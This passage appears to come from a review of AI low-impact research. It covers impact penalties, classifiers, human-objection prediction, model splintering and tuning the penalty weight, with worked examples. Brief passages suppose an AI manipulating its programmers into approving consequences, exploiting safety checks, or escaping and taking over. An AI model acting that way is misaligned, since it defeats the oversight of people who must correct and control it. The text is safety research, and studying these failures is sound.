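Naiff and Goel also argue that the classifier mainly has to be accurate about low-impact actions, because those are the ones the agent should take. For other actions, it only needs to steer the agent back towards low impact. But if the classifier rates a disastrous action as harmless, the agent will treat it as low-impact. The classifier therefore must not give any disastrous action a low rating, including those nobody had thought of when people gave their ratings.

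In March 2023, Naiff and Goel saw ChatGPT as an early example of this approach. Its developers had used human feedback to train it to refuse certain kinds of conversation, and Naiff and Goel compared these refusals to the null action. Users found many ways around its safety checks. Naiff and Goel thought training a model to avoid high impact in general might be harder to get around than training it case by case, though the model might still learn to exploit the check.

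### Predicting what people would object to

A commenter on *Low impact* suggested that the agent should predict whether a person would call a change problematic, and avoid the change if so. Nobody would need to write down a definition of impact, and an agent that was bad at predicting these judgements could respond to its uncertainty by leaving more things alone.

The commenter argued that this should work at least as well as teaching the agent a measure of impact first. Suppose the agent can learn what a big change is, and 1% of big changes are important to people. A reasonable learner should then predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important.

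In this design, the standard is human judgement, and better prediction brings the agent closer to it. But the agent may gain a reason to influence people rather than its own model. *Low impact* warns that an agent planning across several tasks might manipulate its programmers into giving it lower-impact tasks or approving consequences they would otherwise reject.

Whether the agent benefits from asking people what they think depends on the exact rule. Suppose a change is worth 0.5 to the task and there is a 30% chance that people would object. Under the commenter's rule, an agent that doesn't ask predicts no objection, goes ahead and scores 0.5. If it asks first, it hears an objection 30% of the time and does nothing, so its average score drops to 0.35. If the designer instead subtracts the probability of an objection from the score, going ahead without asking scores 0.2 and asking first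 still averages 0.35, so the agent has a reason to ask.

Yudkowsky replied that people can check only so much. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones can cover 440 items a day. If a catastrophic action is 1,000th on the agent's list of possible problems, they will miss it. A better world model could make the list longer. If the agent identifies 100,000 big changes and 1% of them (1,000) are important, the checkers would need 227 days to check everything.

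The article suggests that an impact measure could still help with this, even if it can't be used to control the agent directly. It could sort the changes by size, so that operators see the largest first. This would work well only if the changes people care about are usually among the largest.

The commenter and Yudkowsky disagreed more fundamentally about whether designers need to understand what the agent has learned. The commenter thought machine learning had a better track record than handwritten definitions, and doubted that low impact had a clean definition. Yudkowsky worried that a learned judgement would fail in some strange case once the agent had more options, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. He wanted designers to understand the simple core of low impact, if it has one, so that they would know what the agent had learned.

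The commenter's argument looks stronger now, because language models have become good at predicting ordinary human judgements and no generally accepted definition of impact has emerged. But Yudkowsky's worry also has some support. In tests by Tian and colleagues, planners found plans that scored well under their learned models but failed when carried out.

### When the new model has no atoms

A penalty can also stop working when the agent describes the world in new terms. Yudkowsky's example is a penalty that adds up how far every atom moves. If the AI learns that the world consists of quarks and its new model no longer contains atoms, there is nothing to add up, so the penalty is 0 for every action, including blowing up the house. A frozen model would still contain atoms, but the agent would have to translate its plans from quarks into atoms before that model could evaluate them.

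*Low impact* considers a distance that would work in any representation. For each model the agent might use, there would be a distance ‖o − o′‖ between any two outcomes o and o′. If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and π is the policy under consideration, the penalty is the expected distance between their outcomes:

R = E[‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖]

The distance should give sensible results whether the model contains atoms, quarks or quantum fields. It should also work for simpler models, such as one made of chess moves, so that designers can observe low-impact behaviour early in development. Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that such a distance exists but doesn't say how to construct it.

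Adding up the movement of quarks instead of atoms wouldn't work. Glass is mostly silicon dioxide, whose atoms contain an average of 20 protons and neutrons, each made of three quarks, so the penalty for moving a glass vase would be about 60 times as large as before. Dividing every penalty by 60 wouldn't restore the old ones, because a hydrogen atom usually contains 3 quarks and a lead atom about 620. Moving a lead atom would still count about 200 times as much as moving a hydrogen atom, when the two used to count the same.

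Measuring how much mass moves, and how far, would solve this problem, because the vase weighs the same in both models. (The designer would have to count more than the masses of the quarks, which make up only about 1% of the total. Most of the rest comes from the energy that holds them together.) But a measure based on mass has the same problem as in the earlier example of an AI whose actions shift the planets' orbits.

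Measured as mass times distance, moving the Earth by one millimetre has more than 10,000 times the impact of moving every human body by 1,000 kilometres. An agent that minimised this measure might kill everyone if that helped it correct the planets' orbits. Its model could describe planets and people well, so the failure is not one of translation. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact must account for what people care about.

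Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the broader problem, in which a concept that worked in one model breaks down when the agent moves to a refined one. Suppose the robot's first model has only a variable for whether there is a vase on the shelf. The robot later learns to make replicas, breaks an antique vase and puts a copy in its place. If the variable means "a vase like this is on the shelf", the penalty is 0. If it means "this particular vase is on the shelf", the penalty is 0.5. The two definitions gave the same answer in every situation that the old model covered, so the old test results can't be used to tell which one the designer intended, and the agent would do well to ask.

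In some cases, the penalty should fall when the model changes. Naiff and Goel point out that people who lose their religious faith may stop thinking that private blasphemy has a high impact. In their new view, it offends nobody. As with the atoms, what made the action important has disappeared from the model, but most of these people would accept the change.

A rule that drops every concept missing from the new model would therefore handle blasphemy correctly and atoms incorrectly, while a rule that preserves every old penalty would do the reverse. To handle both correctly, the agent needs to know why people cared about each concept. Naiff and Goel allow the concept of impact to change or be replaced, as long as the result still matches what people care about.

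Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables partly avoids this problem, because the signal on the stock exchange's wire stays the same variable even if the agent adopts a new theory of economics. A new theory of physics would be harder to handle, since the agent would have to find the wire in its new model. The agent could also send the expected numbers down the wire itself.

Naiff and Goel propose testing these problems in toy worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and has an imperfect model. Researchers could then refine the model and see which impact measures stop working.

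### Resetting the penalty weight

Designers who can't keep the penalty stable could adjust its weight, μ, instead. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious method, which is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. They don't consider this especially safe, because the designers don't know the right value in advance. They might lower μ a million times without effect and then, on the next step, go straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour.

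A simple case shows how narrow the safe range can be. Suppose a tidy plan has task value v₁ and penalty R₁, and a ruinous plan has a higher task value v₂ and a higher penalty R₂. The agent chooses the tidy plan if

(v₂ − v₁)/(R₂ − R₁) < μ < v₁/R₁

The agent chooses the ruinous plan if μ is below this range, and the tidy plan isn't worth doing if μ is above it. A safe range exists only if the tidy plan has more task value per unit of penalty than the ruinous one. The table uses the earlier task values of 0.8 and 1 and keeps the ruinous plan's penalty at 0.9. The last column shows how many times a designer who starts at the top of the range could cut μ by 10% and stay within the range.

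| Tidy plan's penalty | Safe range for μ | Cuts of 10% within the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 to 8 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 2 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 to 1.33 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 to 1.14 | 1 |
| 0.75 | none | – |

If the tidy plan's penalty is 0.7, a designer who halves μ at each step will probably miss the safe range. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have left it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they can't.

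Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection is that there may be no safe range. People might report and discuss anything the AI does, and this could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. If the AI can predict these effects, even a modest success receives a large penalty.

One of their solutions is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty. Suppose the AI sends a message. The penalty compares the resulting world with one in which the AI was off and a random generator happened to produce the same message. The AI then gets no penalty for the message's effects, but it still gets one for escaping and taking over the world. The message can still be dangerous, so people have to be careful how they use it.

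Naiff and Goel suggest borrowing from how investors balance risk and return. An agent might consider only plans on the efficient frontier, where no other plan achieves more without a larger impact. This rule also depends on informative penalties. When saturation gives the tidy and ruinous plans the same penalty, the rule excludes the tidy plan because the ruinous one achieves more for the same measured impact.

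Even a well-chosen weight may not suit the next model. In the first row of the table, with μ at 1, the agent chooses the tidy plan. If a change from modelling atoms to modelling quarks multiplies both penalties by 60, the agent does nothing, and people will notice. If finer predictions instead shrink both penalties to a tenth, as can happen with Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-difference formula, the tidy plan scores 0.79 and the ruinous one 0.91. The agent then switches to the ruinous plan without first becoming inactive, so people get no warning from inactivity. Dividing the penalty by a scale, as Turner and colleagues do, cancels such changes if the scale grows or shrinks by the same factor, but it doesn't help when a new model changes some penalties more than others.

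To be safe, designers would have to raise μ again after every significant change to the model and repeat the slow descent, with the same risk of missing the safe range. Some errors can't be fixed this way. The frozen penalty for shaking the vase off its shelf is 0, so driving at full speed scores 0.98 whatever the weight. Overman and Bayati automate the adjustment, using a penalty based on outside scorers. Their method raises the weight after observed violations and lowers it after safe actions, so it corrects the weight only after a violation has occurred.
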